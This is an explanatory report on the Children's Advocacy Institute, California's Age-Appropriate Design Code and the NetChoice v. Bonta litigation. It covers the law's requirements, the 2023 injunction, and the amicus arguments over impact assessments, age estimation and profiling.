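# The Children's Advocacy Institute, the California Age-Appropriate Design Code and NetChoice v. Bonta

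## The Institute, the 2022 law and the Institute's support for it

The Children's Advocacy Institute (CAI) is one of thirteen organisations and individuals that signed a friend-of-the-court brief defending the California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, a 2022 state law on how online services treat users under 18. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, had sued to block the law and won a first injunction in 2023. Lawyers at the New York firm Eisenberg & Baum wrote the brief for a coalition headed by Fairplay (2023), a group that campaigns against marketing to children.

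CAI is an academic, research and advocacy organisation founded in 1989 and part of the University of San Diego School of Law. Technology is only part of its work. Since 1997 it has published an annual report card on how California legislators vote on bills that affect children. The *Children's Legislative Report Card* (2025) covers forty bills, on subjects from foster care and child poverty to youth justice and online protection. Ed Howard, CAI's senior counsel, speaks for it on technology bills.

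### What the law requires

The Design Code (AB 2273 as a bill, and CAADCA in many court papers) applies to businesses that are already covered by the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's general privacy statute, and that offer an online service, product or feature "likely to be accessed by children". According to *AB 2246 (Wicks)* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill, the Consumer Privacy Act covers businesses that earn more than $25 million a year or share the information of at least 100,000 consumers a year.

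The text of the law, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2273* (2022), gives six indicators for deciding which services those are:

- the service is directed to children, as the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) defines that;
- reliable evidence about the audience shows that a significant number of children routinely use it;
- it carries advertisements marketed to children;
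- it is substantially similar to a service that children routinely use;
- it has design elements known to interest children, such as games, cartoons, music or celebrities;
- the company's own research shows that children make up a significant part of the audience.

The law does not cover broadband and telecommunications services or the delivery or use of a physical product. It still reaches much further than COPPA, which protects children under 13 and applies to a general-audience site only if the operator actually knows that such a child is using it. Legislative staff argued in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2273 (Wicks)* (2022) that the actual-knowledge rule had given platforms a reason to ignore how old their users were.

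Before it offers a new service to the public, a covered business must complete a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a written report on the risks to children. The report must address eight questions where they apply. Four concern whether the design could expose children to harmful or "potentially harmful" content, contacts or conduct. The others concern algorithms, targeted advertising, the collection of sensitive personal information, and features that prolong use (the statute lists autoplay, rewards for time spent and notifications). The business must then document any risk of "material detriment" that arises from its data practices and make a plan, with a timetable, to reduce or remove the risk before children get access. It must review each DPIA every two years. DPIAs are not public, but the business must give them to the state Attorney General within five business days of a written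 request.

Legislators defined the DPIA as a survey of risks from a company's "data management practices", yet the first question on the list is about the content children might come across. To answer it, a business has to decide which content is potentially harmful and write that judgment down. NetChoice later based a free-speech argument on this requirement.

The business must also estimate the ages of its child users, with a certainty that matches the risks of its data practices, or else give all users the protections due to children. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected in the spring of 2022 that companies would respond by checking everyone's age and would collect more personal data in the process. Committee staff replied that the required certainty depends on the risk, so a service that collects no location data would need a lighter check. The bill's author,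 Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, added a rule that companies may not use age data for other purposes or keep it longer than they need to estimate age. This answers part of the objection, but a company that wants to treat adults differently from children still has to tell them apart.

Default privacy settings for children must offer a high level of privacy unless the business can show a compelling reason why another setting is in the children's best interests. The business must write its privacy notices and terms of service in language that suits the age of the likely readers, and it must enforce the terms it publishes. It must also give children usable tools for reporting concerns. If a parent or anyone else can monitor a child or track the child's location through the service, the child must get an obvious signal while that is happening.

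The law also bars a business from using a child's personal information in a way that it knows, or has reason to know, is "materially detrimental" to the child's health or well-being. Unless it has a compelling reason in children's best interests, a business may not collect, sell, share or keep information that the service does not need, or use information for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. It may not by default profile children, which means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict their interests, behaviour or other traits. To do so, it must have appropriate safeguards, and the profiling must either be necessary for the part of the service that the child is actively and knowingly using or have a compelling reason in children's best interests. Precise location data are also off limits by default unless the service strictly needs them, and then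 only for as long as it needs them and with an obvious sign to the child. Finally, a business may not use dark patterns, interface designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make, to get children to hand over extra information, give up privacy protections or do something materially detrimental to themselves.

Only the Attorney General can enforce the law. Penalties reach $2,500 per affected child for each negligent violation and $7,500 for each intentional one. A business can avoid liability by curing the violation within 90 days of written notice. The Legislature tied this opportunity to cure to the DPIA requirements.

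### A video app under the Code

The law can cover a general-audience video app with a personalised feed solely because the company's own research shows that many of its users are between 13 and 17, even if the company never tried to attract teenagers.

Suppose it now wants to add live streaming. Before launch, its staff must write a DPIA that considers, among other things, whether strangers could use the live chat to contact minors and whether alerts for new streams will keep teenagers on the app longer. If they find that the handling of teenagers' data creates a risk, for instance because the app suggests young streamers to unknown adults, they need a plan, with dates, for dealing with it before any teenager can use the feature.

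The company next has to choose between estimating ages and giving everybody the teenage settings. Teenagers' accounts would presumably be private by default. A "videos near me" search could use precise location only while the search runs, and would have to show a visible sign that it was doing so. The company could not pass the viewing history it gathered to run the feed to an advertising broker. A consent screen with a bright "share my contacts" button and a barely legible "not now" would likely be a dark pattern.

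The feed itself is the hard case because it works by profiling. The company would have to show safeguards and then argue that a teenager who opens the feed is actively and knowingly using a feature that needs profiling. That argument looks plausible if the teenager has chosen the feed, but weaker if the feed starts automatically. If the company negligently violated the law and 100,000 children were affected, the maximum penalty would be $250 million.

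Several large companies had by then made changes of this kind for Britain. The group Oakland Privacy listed some of them in a letter that the Assembly committee quoted: YouTube had turned off autoplay and made uploads from under-18s private by default, TikTok had set accounts to private, and Instagram had stopped unknown adults from messaging minors.

### The British model and the bill's passage

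California copied the idea from the United Kingdom's Age Appropriate Design Code, a set of fifteen standards that the Information Commissioner, the country's privacy regulator, wrote under British data protection law. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, accepted that companies were operating under the British code but argued that California's version would work differently. They said that the Commissioner's office explains its standards at length and lets firms correct mistakes before it fines them, while California would be writing what read like "industry best practices" directly into statute.

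They also complained that the bill was vague, and they won on one point. As introduced, the bill would have required every covered business to consider the "best interests of children" and put those interests ahead of commercial ones. Committee staff agreed that this would be hard to turn into a workable statutory duty, and Wicks moved it into the law's opening declarations. But the phrase, and the uncertainty staff had noticed, remained in the exceptions. A business that wants to depart from the default settings or the limits on data use still has to show a compelling reason in children's best interests.

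Wicks, a Democrat from Oakland, and Jordan Cunningham, a Republican from San Luis Obispo County, led the bill. Plural Policy's *AB 2273* (2022) records that the Assembly passed it 72–0 on 26 May 2022, the Senate passed it 33–0 at the end of August, and the Assembly accepted the Senate's changes 75–0. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 15 September 2022, and its main duties were to begin on 1 July 2024. In the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom Signs First-in-Nation Bill Protecting Children's Online Data and Privacy*, Cunningham welcomed the law but said there was "more work to do", because certain companies "design their products to addict kids". He had spent much of that year on a bill about such products, with CAI as a sponsor.

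### AB 2408, the bill that CAI sponsored

Cunningham and Wicks introduced AB 2408, the Social Media Platform Duty to Children Act, in February 2022 with CAI's backing. The version they put forward in March would have let parents sue for damages if their children became addicted to a social media app, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California bill would let parents sue social media companies for addicting kids* (2022).

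The version that reached the Senate in June treated addictive design as negligence. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2408 (Cunningham)* (2022), a family would have had to prove that a design feature was a substantial factor in the child's addiction and harm, that the company could reasonably have foreseen this, and that the child became addicted and suffered harm as a result. The bill defined "addiction" as a preoccupation with a platform, or difficulty giving it up despite wanting to, that also caused physical, mental, emotional, developmental or material harm. Opponents calculated that a single class action could approach half a billion dollars and said that platforms would shut teenagers out.

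Cunningham then agreed to remove the private lawsuits and liability for past conduct. That left public prosecutors to enforce the ban, with a penalty of up to $250,000 for each knowing and wilful violation. A platform would have a defence if it audited its features at least every quarter and corrected any risky one within 30 days. The Children's Advocacy Institute's July fact sheet, *AB 2408 (Cunningham and Wicks)* (2022), describes this narrower bill. It would have covered social media companies with revenue of $100 million or more a year and imposed no liability for content that users upload.

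Despite the concessions, the bill died in the Senate on 11 August 2022 without a public vote, according to the Children's Advocacy Institute's *Social Media Platform Duty to Children Act* (2022). On the same day, the Senate Appropriations Committee approved AB 2273 by 5 votes to 0.

Both bills covered features such as autoplay and notifications. Under AB 2408, the video app could have launched autoplay without writing anything down, and the company would have been liable only if a prosecutor showed that the feature was addicting children and that the company knew or should have known it. The Design Code requires the company to assess autoplay in advance. Skipping the assessment is a violation even if no child is harmed, but a teenager's inability to stop watching does not by itself put the company in breach. The AB 2408 audit was optional and gave the company a defence, whereas the DPIA is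 compulsory and the state can demand to read it. This difference matters a great deal for a free-speech challenge, because an order to write a report is much easier to attack as compelled speech than a rule against causing an injury.

AB 2408 would also have faced a First Amendment challenge. Senate staff thought it could survive because liability depended on harmful design, regardless of content. The Electronic Frontier Foundation disputed that the two could be separated, arguing that a notification that a friend has commented is a design feature but also a way of delivering what the friend wrote.

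### What CAI did for the Design Code in 2022

CAI is not listed as a supporter of AB 2273, the Design Code, in either of two legislative analyses from 2022. The Assembly committee's analysis for its hearing of 19 April lists 40 organisations in support. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 2273* (2022), with positions verified on 22 August, lists 49 named supporters, including the Attorney General and the gaming company Roblox. The bill's sponsors were 5Rights Foundation, a British children's-rights charity, and Common Sense, an American group that reviews media for families. Common Sense also sponsored AB 2408, alongside CAI.

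A coalition letter of 13 April 2022, *In Support of the California Age Appropriate Design Code*, is less conclusive, since its text refers only to "the undersigned" and names no organisation. CAI probably did not sign it. The Assembly committee's analysis quotes the letter's opening paragraphs at length, and it would be a little odd for staff who had the letter to leave a signatory off a supporter list compiled the same week.

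CAI also has a report card for 2022. If it includes AB 2273, then CAI counted a vote for the bill as a vote for children. That would show some approval, but much less support than sponsoring the bill or lobbying for it.

No document from 2022 that records positions on the Design Code shows CAI supporting it. CAI's earliest recorded support is the brief of 20 December 2023, fifteen months after the governor signed the law. The Center for Digital Democracy, a co-signatory, announced the filing in *Advocates File Amicus in Support of the California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act*, which lists CAI fifth. CAI had not joined Fairplay's previous brief, filed in the trial court. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2023), an order on outside briefs, shows that Fairplay filed that one with only the Public Health Advocacy Institute.

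CAI's absence from the supporter lists is weak evidence of its view of the bill, because the lists record only who registered a position, and an organisation can favour a bill without registering. Only six of the thirteen signatories of December 2023 appear on the Senate's list of August 2022. Similarly, NetChoice is on neither of the two opposition lists for AB 2273, although it registered against AB 2408. Most likely, CAI put its effort into the bill it was sponsoring, with the same two legislators.

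CAI's later choices fit that reading. In 2023 it supported another bill against addictive design (Children's Advocacy Institute, *SB 680 (Skinner)*) and co-sponsored AB 1394, which addresses platforms that facilitate the commercial sexual exploitation of children. In 2026 it backed AB 2, which raises the penalties for platforms whose carelessness injures a child. Wicks carried AB 2246 that year to re-enact much of the Design Code, but the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2246 (Wicks)* (2026) does not list CAI among the supporters, and CAI's *Bills for this Session* does not include the bill. The Design Code differs from most of the laws CAI has wanted, which make platforms pay for the harm they do.

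### The legal terms

NetChoice asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that blocks a law while a challenge to it is pending. To get one, a challenger must show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favour an order. A judge who grants one has found that the challenger is likely to win but has not finally decided the case.

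NetChoice also brought a facial challenge, a claim that a law is invalid in general. If the video app brought an as-applied challenge instead, it would argue only that the law is invalid as enforced against it. Under the First Amendment, a facial challenge succeeds if the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones, so the court has to consider everyone the law covers, including businesses that are nothing like a social network.

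The level of scrutiny a court applies to a law depends on how the law affects speech. A law that regulates speech because of its content normally gets strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Most laws fail this test. A content-neutral law gets intermediate scrutiny, under which it must be narrowly tailored to a significant interest but need not be the least restrictive option. Rules on advertising and similar business speech get commercial speech scrutiny, which is also more lenient than strict scrutiny. Such a rule must directly advance a substantial interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. Vagueness is a separate defect, in which a law does not make clear what it forbids. A court can block a provision for vagueness without deciding how much protection the speech deserves.

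## NetChoice's case against the law and the 2023 injunction

NetChoice sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on 14 December 2022, three months after the governor signed the Design Code and about eighteen months before companies had to comply with it. NetChoice's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2022) challenges the law as a restriction on speech "styled as a privacy regulation". Two of its six claims concern free speech, one under the First Amendment and one for vagueness. The other four rest on the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches, the Constitution's Commerce Clause, COPPA, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

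NetChoice argued on free-speech grounds that algorithms, recommendations and targeted advertising deliver speech, so regulating them regulates speech. It also argued that minors have a right to receive speech. It relied on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and held that a state's power to protect children "does not include a free-floating power to restrict the ideas" they encounter. Because the Design Code counts everyone under 18 as a child, NetChoice expected it to apply to most of the commercial internet, including national newspapers, sports leagues, e-book apps, cooking blogs and suicide-prevention services.

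### The four arguments

NetChoice argued that a DPIA makes a company state opinions on contested questions. The report must cover "potentially harmful" content, yet the law does not define harm. A news site might have to record that pictures of the war in Ukraine could make teenagers anxious. A streaming service might have to consider whether suggesting the next cartoon could hurt a child who should be doing homework. Under *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), a law that makes people say things they otherwise would not alters the content of their speech, which normally triggers strict scrutiny. The assessments would also take a lot of work. Mike Masnick, who runs the technology site Techdirt, thought he might need separate ones for his comment section, his podcast, his search box and his T-shirt sales.

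NetChoice also argued that the duty to plan against each identified risk turns companies into "roving censors". If the risk is that a 15-year-old will read a frank article about self-harm, the easiest plan is to take the article down or keep teenagers out. NetChoice calculated that penalties for merely negligent errors could exceed $20 billion, so a cautious company would remove more than it had to. The duty to enforce published terms would add to the pressure, because the state could second-guess a site's decision to leave one post up and remove another.

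NetChoice overstated part of this argument. It said the law required firms to "prioritize" speech that serves children's well-being, but that idea appears only in the Legislature's opening declarations, where it concerns commercial interests. The plan also has to address risks from a company's data practices, and publishing an article is not a data practice. Still, the statute requires the report on which the plan depends to address harmful content, and a cautious lawyer would probably advise the company to treat harmful content and data risks together.

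NetChoice objected to both ways a company can comply with the age-estimation requirement. A company that estimates ages does not know how much certainty is "reasonable", so NetChoice argued that it will tend to ask for identity documents or face scans. Adults then lose the ability to browse anonymously, and the company holds sensitive data that thieves can steal. NetChoice also cited a French regulator's report that 23% of minors say they can bypass blocking measures. A company that does not estimate ages has to give adults the settings meant for children. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, added in a supporting brief that any age check slows people down and that many leave the page.

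NetChoice argued that the law was too vague because companies cannot tell what "materially detrimental", "well-being" and "best interests" mean, which lets the Attorney General decide afterwards. For instance, if a site is open to children of 4, 8 and 15, the statute does not specify which of them its privacy notice should suit. NetChoice also read the ban on harmful uses of "a child's" data to mean that harm to a single child would be enough to violate it. Legislative staff had also doubted that "best interests" could work as a statutory duty, which lends the vagueness argument some support.

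### The industry and the civil liberties groups

Ten amicus briefs supported NetChoice in February 2024, when it was defending its injunction on appeal. *Reviewing Amicus Briefs Filed in Appeal of California Age Appropriate Design Code* (Miller, Hendrix and colleagues, 2024) summarises all ten. Those who filed the briefs agreed that the Act should stay blocked but disagreed on whether a state may restrict what companies do with personal data.

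The industry's lawyers mostly treated the use of data as part of publishing. The *Brief of Amicus Curiae Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) defended a company's editorial right to choose and recommend content, and described the profiling rule as "effectively prohibiting all content recommendations to persons under 18". That overstates the rule, because the Act allows profiling that is necessary for a feature the child is actively using. Miller and colleagues report that the International Center for Law & Economics argued that collecting data to curate speech or target advertisements is itself protected, and that restrictions on it deserve strict scrutiny. That view would leave many ordinary privacy laws open to constitutional challenge.

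Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology-industry coalition whose corporate partners include Amazon, Apple and Google, focused more on users. Its brief's co-signatories from outside the industry included the Trevor Project, which runs crisis services for LGBTQ young people, and the First Amendment Coalition. The groups warned that websites might ban anything that someone could call unsuitable for children, or lock users under 18 out of much of the internet, and gave sexual health information as one example.

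The ACLU (2024), the national civil liberties organisation, opposed the Act because of its content rules. It feared that the ban on "materially detrimental" uses of a child's information could reach criticism of a child who posts racist videos, or articles in which survivors of school shootings recount their experiences. But it defended ordinary privacy law in the same brief. The ACLU of Northern California argued that a state may limit how companies collect, use and share the data they receive in exchange for a service, and may require the most private settings by default. It added that a state may make companies disclose plain facts, for instance that they are monitoring a user's location.

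The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology took much the same position. In their *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2024), they attacked the age checks and the vague standards and asked the court to strike down the whole Act. They then devoted more than half of their argument to protecting other privacy statutes. They reasoned that rules on consumer data should face intermediate scrutiny because they concern private matters in which businesses have only an economic interest. If California rewrote the Act as a pure privacy law, CCIA's objection to the profiling rule would remain, whereas the ACLU's would largely disappear.

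### Why the judge treated the law as a regulation of speech

Judge Beth Labson Freeman of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California heard the motion on 27 July 2023, with briefs from seven sets of outside parties. The list of lawyers in the published decision includes CAI among sixteen names on Fairplay's trial-court brief, but Freeman cites the brief as the work of Fairplay and the Public Health Advocacy Institute alone. Courts often shorten such citations, so the longer list is probably right. If so, CAI was defending the Design Code in court before the hearing, and its December 2023 brief was not its first.

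Freeman granted the injunction on 18 September 2023. In her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023), she first had to decide whether the First Amendment applied. California argued that the Act regulates the collection and use of children's data, which is conduct, and that companies remain free to show children anything as long as they do not use the children's data to do it.

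Freeman rejected this mainly because of *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Vermont had restricted the sale and use of records showing which drugs individual doctors prescribed. Drug companies wanted the records for marketing, and the Supreme Court treated the restriction as one on speech. Freeman read *Sorrell* to mean that a law limiting the "availability and use" of information by some speakers and for some purposes regulates expression. It troubled her that the Design Code binds certain for-profit businesses but not charities or public bodies. California replied that the doctors in *Sorrell* could have kept their records from being sold, while children cannot. She answered that the Supreme Court's reasoning had not depended on where the information came from.

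The judge concluded that the Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) requirement regulated speech because it "facially requires a business to express its ideas and analysis about likely harm". The age estimation requirement also did, in her view, because the checks would probably keep both adults and children away from some content. However, she rejected NetChoice's argument that the Act regulates speech merely because a company must look at its own content to learn whether the Act covers it.

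### Why she used the more lenient test

NetChoice wanted strict scrutiny. Freeman found that it had argued "in fairly conclusory fashion" that the Act reaches more than commercial speech, and she thought some provisions, such as the limits on selling data, might well concern only commercial speech. She assumed that the more lenient commercial speech scrutiny applied, because the Act failed even that test and so would also fail strict scrutiny. This approach helped NetChoice in the short run but left open which test should apply.

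Under commercial speech scrutiny, California bore the burden of proof. Freeman accepted that protecting children is a substantial interest. California's expert, Dr Jenny Radesky, gave evidence that weak privacy settings expose children to unwanted contact and that profiling steers them towards advertisements for extreme dieting. Freeman's concern was that the Act's remedies did not adequately fit these harms.

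### How the main provisions failed

California defended the DPIA by arguing that companies now fix dangerous features only after children get hurt. Snapchat, for example, had dropped a filter displaying the user's speed after teenagers drove recklessly with it. Freeman accepted that the harm was real but doubted that the DPIA would reduce it. Radesky blamed the design of products, whereas the Act makes companies assess risks from their "data management practices". More importantly, a company has to write a plan to reduce the risks, but "there is no actual requirement to adhere to such a plan". Freeman therefore found that the reports gave "only ineffective or remote support" to California's aim.

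The point about design is hard to follow, since Freeman had earlier quoted the statute's language on whether the "design" of a service could harm children. Her point about the plan is stronger, but it is hard to reconcile with NetChoice's censorship argument, because a plan that a company may ignore does not force it to remove anything. NetChoice could fairly reply that a company that reported a danger to the Attorney General and then did nothing would find it hard to deny, under the Act's other provisions, that it knew of the harm.

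The age estimation requirement failed because it seemed to the court "actually likely to exacerbate the problem" of poor privacy. Companies would make users, including children, "divulge additional personal information". California argued that estimating age is less intrusive than verifying it and that minimally invasive tools exist, but its own evidence described face scans and biometric signals from devices.

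A company could avoid all this by giving everyone the children's protections. Freeman agreed that doing so "would clearly advance" privacy, but objected that it would reduce adults to "reading only what is fit for children", a phrase from *Butler v. Michigan* (1957). She was assuming that privacy settings filter content. California denied this, but Freeman noted that the state did not deny wanting to reduce the amount of harmful material children see, and she inferred that adults with the same settings would see less of it too.

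Freeman accepted that companies use profiling to sort children into audiences for products linked to smoking, gambling and extreme weight loss. But she reasoned that profiling can also lead a gay teenager in a hostile town to support, or a pregnant teenager to medical information, and that the rule seemed likely to "discard these beneficial aspects of targeted information along with harmful content". Her examples came from a trial-court brief by Chamber of Progress, IP Justice and LGBT Tech. She found the exception for profiling in children's best interests inadequate because what serves those interests is "not an objective standard but rather a contentious topic of political debate". California pointed out that children could still ask a service for the topics they wanted. Freeman took this as an admission that the rule would stop some useful profiling.

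Seven other provisions also failed. Freeman found no proof that simpler privacy notices would help children, or that using data for a second purpose hurts them. She saw no clear link between the rule on dark patterns and the harms California had named. She wrote that the limits on collecting and sharing data threw out "the baby with the bathwater". For several provisions, she relied on a prediction from the New York Times and the Student Press Law Center that news organisations would almost certainly shut out under-18s. The Student Press Law Center's *Amicus brief in NetChoice v. Bonta (N.D. Calif., 2023)* (2023) presents the publishers' worry about the undefined word "harmful". Freeman described the prediction as evidence, but it came from an interested party's legal argument, and she did not test it against how publishers had behaved under the British code.

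Freeman ruled against the Act's limits on data collection and dark patterns, and against its requirement that companies follow their own privacy policies. EFF and CDT supported NetChoice but thought her reasoning here went too far. They argued on appeal that measures of these kinds are narrowly tailored ways to protect privacy.

### Why she blocked the whole Act

NetChoice had not challenged a few provisions, including the limits on precise location data and the duty to tell children when someone is tracking them. California asked to keep these. Freeman refused because California law allows a court to save part of a statute only if that part can operate independently, and the Act had no clause preserving its valid parts if others were struck down.

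Freeman concluded that the state could not enforce the rest of the Act without the DPIA rules. A company gets a chance to correct violations only if it has substantially complied with those rules, so without them the state could not run the correction procedure that enforcement depends on. She saw a second obstacle in age estimation, which she called the "linchpin" of most of the Act, because a company has to know which users are children before it can treat them differently. The injunction took effect at once, more than nine months before the main duties were due to begin.

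Because Freeman found that the law likely violated the First Amendment, she did not rule on vagueness, although her doubts about the terms "materially detrimental" and "best interests" had already counted against several provisions. She also did not rule on NetChoice's prior restraint and overbreadth arguments or its Commerce Clause claim. Her initial view was that neither COPPA nor Section 230 would justify an injunction.

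## The defence of the law that the Institute signed

California appealed the injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and filed its opening brief in the case, No. 23-2969, on 13 December 2023. Its outside supporters filed their briefs on 20 December. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC)'s case page, *NetChoice v. Bonta (CAADC)*, lists eleven from that day, including one from pediatricians and psychologists and another from 21 state attorneys general. CAI signed the brief that Fairplay led.

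The signatories were eleven organisations and two former Facebook employees: Arturo Béjar, who had been responsible for child safety on the engineering side, and Frances Haugen, a product manager who exposed internal company research in 2021. The Tech Justice Law Project helped pay for the brief but did not sign it. CAI's only visible contributions are its name and a one-sentence description of its work. The lawyers at Eisenberg & Baum drew on a Fairplay report, a Common Sense study and Béjar's testimony to the Senate, but cited nothing by CAI.

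### Data capitalism

The coalition's premise was that the Design Code regulates "data capitalism", not speech. It used the term for a business model in which companies extract personal data from their users and make money from it, either by building other products or by selling it to advertisers. On this view, platforms carry posts and videos to keep users supplying data. Fairplay and its co-signatories wrote that the trial court "fell for NetChoice's misdirection" when it treated the case as one about speech.

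This fairly describes how much of the industry makes its money, but it does not settle the legal question. A newspaper also sells its readers' attention to advertisers, and it is still a speaker. *Sorrell*, the case Freeman had mainly relied on, was also about a trade in data.

In *Sorrell*, the Supreme Court contrasted Vermont's law with the federal health privacy statute, HIPAA, which restricts the disclosure of medical records much more generally. The coalition argued that the Design Code resembles HIPAA because it too combines limits on data with risk analysis and privacy notices. However, the Court said only that a law like HIPAA would present a different case, and HIPAA does not require hospitals to assess whether lawful reading matter is harmful.

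The premise best supports the rules on selling, sharing and keeping children's data, but the coalition did not argue for those. Its three arguments concerned the DPIA, age estimation and profiling, which left the state and its other supporters to defend the other seven of the ten provisions that Freeman had ruled against. The coalition also did not address the complaint that the law's terms were vague.

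### Is a DPIA like a report on a chemical release?

The coalition argued that a DPIA is an ordinary compliance report. European data protection law requires one for high-risk uses of personal data, and Colorado, Connecticut and Virginia have similar rules. No court had held that those laws violate free speech, though that may be because nobody had challenged them.

The lawyers listed 24 federal reporting requirements to show how common such duties are. Public companies must describe their risks to investors, employers must record workplace injuries, drug makers must pass on reports of side effects, and airlines must report tarmac delays of more than three hours. In a second table, the lawyers listed nine labelling rules for products such as pesticides, alcohol and textiles. The coalition warned that Freeman's reasoning could also "swallow up nutrition labels" and financial reporting.

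The first table includes the Toxics Release Inventory, under which factories report the toxic chemicals they release. Regulators decide which chemicals count, so the plant manager doesn't have to judge what is toxic, and an inspector can check the quantities. Suppose the video app hosts a frank film about anorexia. To decide whether the film is "potentially harmful", the company's staff have to predict how teenagers will react and weigh the viewer who imitates what she sees against the one who recognises her own illness and asks for help. Two honest companies could reach opposite answers, and no inspector could show which was wrong. Unlike releasing toxic chemicals, showing the film is also constitutionally protected, because it is lawful speech.

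Other entries are more like the DPIA. Large banks must write "living wills", which are plans for their own collapse, and some oil facilities must plan for a worst-case spill. These reports require prediction and judgment, and, like the DPIA, they pair a risk with a plan. A report is therefore not unconstitutional merely because its author must make difficult guesses. Living wills differ from the DPIA, however, because a bank can write one without judging what its customers read.

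The comparison is much more convincing for the parts of the DPIA that do not concern content. Those parts cover how a product works, such as whether strangers can reach minors through a live chat or whether autoplay keeps teenagers watching. If legislators had confined the DPIA to such questions, the coalition's first table would have been a strong reply to NetChoice. The labelling table would still have been a poor fit, because labels are for buyers and a DPIA goes only to the Attorney General.

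### Zauderer and the trade association's reply

The coalition also argued that the DPIA would survive even if the First Amendment applied, relying in part on *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). In that case, an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed the state to require the missing information because an advertiser has little interest in withholding plain facts about its own terms. Fairplay discussed the case in a single paragraph, arguing that courts had since applied it more broadly in favour of regulation.

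CCIA, the technology trade association, replied to the *Zauderer* argument in February 2024. It named two other briefs that had relied on the case, but its answer also applies to Fairplay's brief. As the Ninth Circuit reads *Zauderer*, a state may compel a business to make a statement under this lenient test only if the statement is "purely factual", uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome.

CCIA's first objection was that a DPIA is not commercial speech. Commercial speech, at its core, proposes a transaction. A DPIA offers nothing for sale, and customers never see it.

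CCIA's second objection was that the contents are neither factual nor uncontroversial, because a company has to make judgments about psychology, medicine and cultural norms. It cited *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), in which the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to a California law that made clinics tell patients about publicly funded services, including abortion. It also cited a 2015 ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington against a rule that made manufacturers say their products had not been found free of minerals that finance war in central Africa. The judges objected that the rule forced a company to "confess blood on its hands". The Securities and Exchange Commission issued that rule, and its forms are the first three entries in Fairplay's table. A duty to report is therefore not exempt from the First Amendment just because it is part of a familiar system of regulation.

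CCIA also made mistakes. It said that the DPIA duty reaches non-profits such as Wikipedia, but the Act covers only for-profit businesses. It compared the DPIA to public self-condemnation, which is hard to reconcile with the report being confidential. Even so, CCIA had the stronger argument about how *Zauderer* applies to the questions about content.

### Age estimation, friction and zero-knowledge proofs

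Freeman had found that age checks would deter people from reading what they wanted. The coalition called this speculation, with some reason, because she had taken the point partly from briefs by Eric Goldman and the New York Times. Goldman's lawyers wrote in Mondaq's *Amicus Brief Outlines Dangers of California's Internet Age Estimation Requirement* that she had cited their brief repeatedly.

The coalition then listed delays that people already accept online. European law makes websites ask visitors about cookies, the small files that can track them. Banks send one-time passwords. Many sites use a CAPTCHA, a puzzle such as picking out photographs of bicycles, to keep out automated programs. YouTube often makes viewers watch an advertisement. According to Fairplay, companies that impose such delays for their own profit cannot credibly object to one that protects children.

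The First Amendment restrains governments, so YouTube's decision to inconvenience its own viewers does not determine what California may order, even if the comparison makes the companies look inconsistent. The comparison also focuses on delay and overlooks privacy. Someone who wants to read about HIV may be willing to spend ten seconds clicking on pictures of bicycles to pass a CAPTCHA, but still refuse to show a website their face.

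The coalition responded to the privacy problem by arguing that a site can check age without learning much else. Serge Egelman, an expert for California, had described zero-knowledge proofs, a technique from the 1980s for proving that a claim is true without revealing anything more. For an age check, an organisation that already knows the user's date of birth, such as a bank, could put a digitally signed credential on the user's phone. To show a site that the user is at least 18, the phone produces a mathematical proof that it holds a valid credential with an early enough date of birth. The site can check the proof without seeing the date or the user's name. The French privacy regulator had published a demonstration of a privacy-preserving age check in 2022.

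With a zero-knowledge proof, another organisation must still establish the user's age first, and many 12-year-olds have no suitable credential. In December 2023, the coalition could say only that applying these proofs to age checks was "feasible". The Act did not require companies to use them, so a company could still choose face scans. The coalition replied that regulation encourages invention, as federal emission limits had encouraged catalytic converters. That may be right in the long run, but companies had to comply from July 2024.

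A more persuasive argument was that large platforms already have the data to estimate ages, so they might not need to ask users for anything new. State attorneys general suing Meta had quoted an internal chart on which Instagram reached roughly 20 to 60 per cent of children in the age groups from 11 to 13. But a chart of whole age groups does not prove that Meta could correctly estimate each user's age. NetChoice's facial challenge also covered businesses without such data, such as a cooking site that has never profiled its readers.

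The coalition also left out the Act's alternative to age estimation, which is to give every user the children's protections. EPIC argued the point in its own brief and added that a company could redesign a service to avoid the privacy risks altogether. The alternative needed a defence because Freeman had already rejected it on the ground that it would limit what adults see.

### Profiling and a doubtful $5.39 trillion

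Third, the coalition argued that the profiling limit responds to practices that journalists and investigators had documented. In 2019 the Guardian and the Danish Broadcasting Corporation found that Facebook had labelled 740,000 children as interested in gambling and 940,000 as interested in alcohol. Earlier reports showed that Facebook could identify when teenagers felt "worthless" or "insecure" and help advertisers reach them. In Fairplay's own research, 43 per cent of LGBTQ teenagers and 35 per cent of others received suggestions or requests several times a day to befriend strangers.

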